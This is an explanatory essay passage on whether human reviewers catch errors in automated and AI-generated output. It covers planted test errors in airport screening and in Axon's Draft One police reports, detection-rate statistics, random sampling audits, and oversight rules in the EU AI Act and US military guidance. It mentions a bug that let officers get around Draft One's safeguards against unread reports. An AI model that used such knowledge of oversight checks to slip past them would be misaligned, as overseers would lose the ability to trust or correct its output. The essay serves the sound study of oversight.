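Airports have used this method since around 2000. Screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Threat image projection software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener should press a button to report it. The software then shows that the threat was fake, records whether the screener caught it, and lets the screener examine the real bag.

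The false images therefore measure screeners' performance and also give them more frequent targets with feedback, which helped in laboratory searches. The records are useful only if someone collects them, and in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Transportation Security Administration's data from these tests were incomplete and that the agency wasn't making full use of them.

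A good score on projected images doesn't mean that a checkpoint is secure. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests included body scans and hand searches, which projected images can't test, so the failure rate isn't comparable with an X-ray score.

Police software has a cruder version. Axon's Draft One uses a language model to draft reports from officers' body-camera audio. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, explains that a department can set it to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, which the officer must find and delete before filing the report. Axon's chief executive conceded that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". The Denver newspaper Westword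 (2025) also reports that not every department uses the option.

Even where departments use the test, a planted error as absurd as a flying squirrel is easy to spot. An officer who skims the draft for something absurd will pass, but could still miss a sentence that attributes a threat to the wrong person. The test can expose officers who don't read the draft at all, but it provides little evidence of how well the others check it.

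It is also hard to find out what officers correct. EFF, an American digital rights group that opposes the software, examined public records and Axon's manuals in 2025. It found that Draft One didn't keep the original draft, so nobody could later compare it with the signed report. The logs that EFF found showed only when an officer requested a draft, signed the disclosure or changed the settings, so they evidently couldn't be used to work out what share of errors officers caught. Axon also told one police department about a bug that had let officers get around its safeguards against unread reports at least three times. California has since passed a law that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report.

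### What a detection rate of 60% means

Suppose the bus company plants 50 errors in copies of its stock summary over several months, and reviewers find 30. The detection rate is 30/50 = 60%. A rough 95% interval, which allows for the luck of a small sample, is

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

where d is the detection rate and n the number of planted errors. Here it is 0.60 ± 0.14, or 46% to 74%. The formula treats the 50 results as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if one tired reviewer was responsible for most of the misses.

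The interval doesn't account for planted errors being easier to find than real ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted errors are slips, such as swapped digits, and ten are conceptual errors, such as counting reserved kits as available, while 80% of the company's real errors are conceptual.

| Type of error | Planted | Found | Detection rate | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20% |
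| Conceptual errors | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% | 100% |

The expected detection rate for real errors is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%, well below the interval. Planting 500 errors in the same proportions would narrow the interval to about 56% to 64% and make the wrong estimate look more certain.

This can badly distort an estimate of how many errors remain. If reviewers also find 12 real errors, a detection rate of 60% implies that there were 20 and 8 remain in the report, while a rate of 30% implies that there were 40 and 28 remain.

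The company can reduce the problem by planting copies of errors that have caused trouble before, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and reporting the detection rate for each type. It should also delete some correct lines, because a test with only wrong figures can't measure omission errors. Rates based on a small number of planted errors are still uncertain. If reviewers find two of ten conceptual errors, for example, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

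Reviewers who know that a test is under way may read more carefully than usual, so planting a few errors throughout the year measures ordinary performance better than a test week does. It also does more to keep reviewers alert. But a planted error that nobody removes becomes a real one, as happened at NORAD in 1979, when test data in its live system looked like a missile attack. The company should therefore plant errors in a review copy, keep a list of them that reviewers can't see, and send out a version without them.

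### Re-checking a random sample

Planted errors test how well reviewers catch mistakes. To estimate how many real errors get past them, the bus company could have someone independently recount 300 randomly chosen lines of the stock summary each quarter, about five every working day. If all 300 are right, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the lines are wrong, because at an error rate of 1% the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

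The lines have to be chosen at random, because an auditor who picks lines that look odd will rarely find errors that look normal, and those are the errors reviewers are most likely to have missed. The person counting shouldn't see the reported figure first, or they may recount until the two agree.

The results give readers the error rate they need to decide when a check is worthwhile. But sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors. If ten of the 4,800 lines are wrong, a sample of 300 will usually contain one or none of them. Any line where an error would be disastrous, such as a building on a target list, needs its own check before anyone acts on it.

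### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control if it would be disproportionate.

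These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, shortly before the original start date of 2 August, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bus company's stock summary would probably not count as high-risk, and the act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

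Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since students in Skitka's study still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after a lesson about it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects the design of systems and the conditions in which people use them. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual but can't stop an employer from allowing reviewers only 20 seconds per case. However, the act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

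It will also be difficult to show that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover oversight requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs a method such as planting errors to find out whether anyone would press it at the right time. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate.

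Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. It also defines words about probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Agencies must review samples of their own finished analyses against these standards.

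The directive counteracts uncertainty absorption if writers follow it, because they report their doubts along with the conclusion. But a chatbot can also write "likely" or describe a source as credible, so a reviewer has to open the source and check where the probability came from. That check might have exposed the false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo before the military began preparing an interception.

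US military guidance on generative AI puts most of the responsibility on the user. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for "a robust review process" because the tools can invent convincing data. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) makes all personnel responsible for verifying output from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, before official use, and holds them accountable for anything they produce with it. The Marine Corps document doesn't specify how to verify output or how much time to allow. For public affairs work, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) requires staff to verify that official information is appropriate to release.

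GenAI.mil also reminds users to double-check everything, according to an announcement from Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. The reminder resembles the "Verify" prompt that had no effect on Skitka's students. The announcement also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling staff to use AI "every single day". According to TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, officials use it to draft reports to Congress, though staff are expected to review them.

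The Pentagon's January strategy puts speed first in developing AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). By February, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Individual users have a clear duty to check AI outputs, but few people are available to find out whether they do.

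### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

Critics argue that many reviewers are there mainly to take responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes such oversight as "procedural theater".

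Hay warns that commanders may also use AI to avoid blame, because following the most advanced tool available is easier to defend than trusting their own judgment and being wrong. A signature on a report can therefore protect the organisation even if the person who signed it blames the computer.

Human review worked in two cases where people could see the evidence and had the authority to act on it. NORAD's staff rejected false missile warnings within minutes, and officials called off the interception of the Chinese ship after reading the underlying intelligence. But the officer who doubted the target in Belgrade had evidence and couldn't stop the strike, and subpostmasters who could see that Horizon was wrong had no power over the Post Office.

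These cases suggest that reviewers need time, sources and authority, but they don't prove that these are enough. Staff at NORAD also had frequent practice, and a warning of imminent nuclear attack gave them a strong reason to check. Experiments on review have mostly varied the information people see or the instructions they receive, and rarely their power to stop a report.

An organisation can work out whether a reviewer has enough time to check a report. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues took an average of 33 seconds to check an answer against three passages. At that speed, a reviewer with 20 minutes can check about 36 lines. If the reviewer has to sign for a 400-line report in that time, the signature can't show that someone checked every line, however well trained or accountable the reviewer is. The organisation could allow more time, limit the signature to the lines the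 reviewer checked, or stop asking for a signature.

Reviewers' authority to stop a report needs to be tested separately from their attention. If a reviewer reports a planted error and a manager still tries to send the report out, the reviewer was paying attention but had no power to stop it. At the bus company, giving reviewers that power could mean letting the Northgate storekeeper hold a transfer until someone has counted the brake kits, even if the operations director ordered it.
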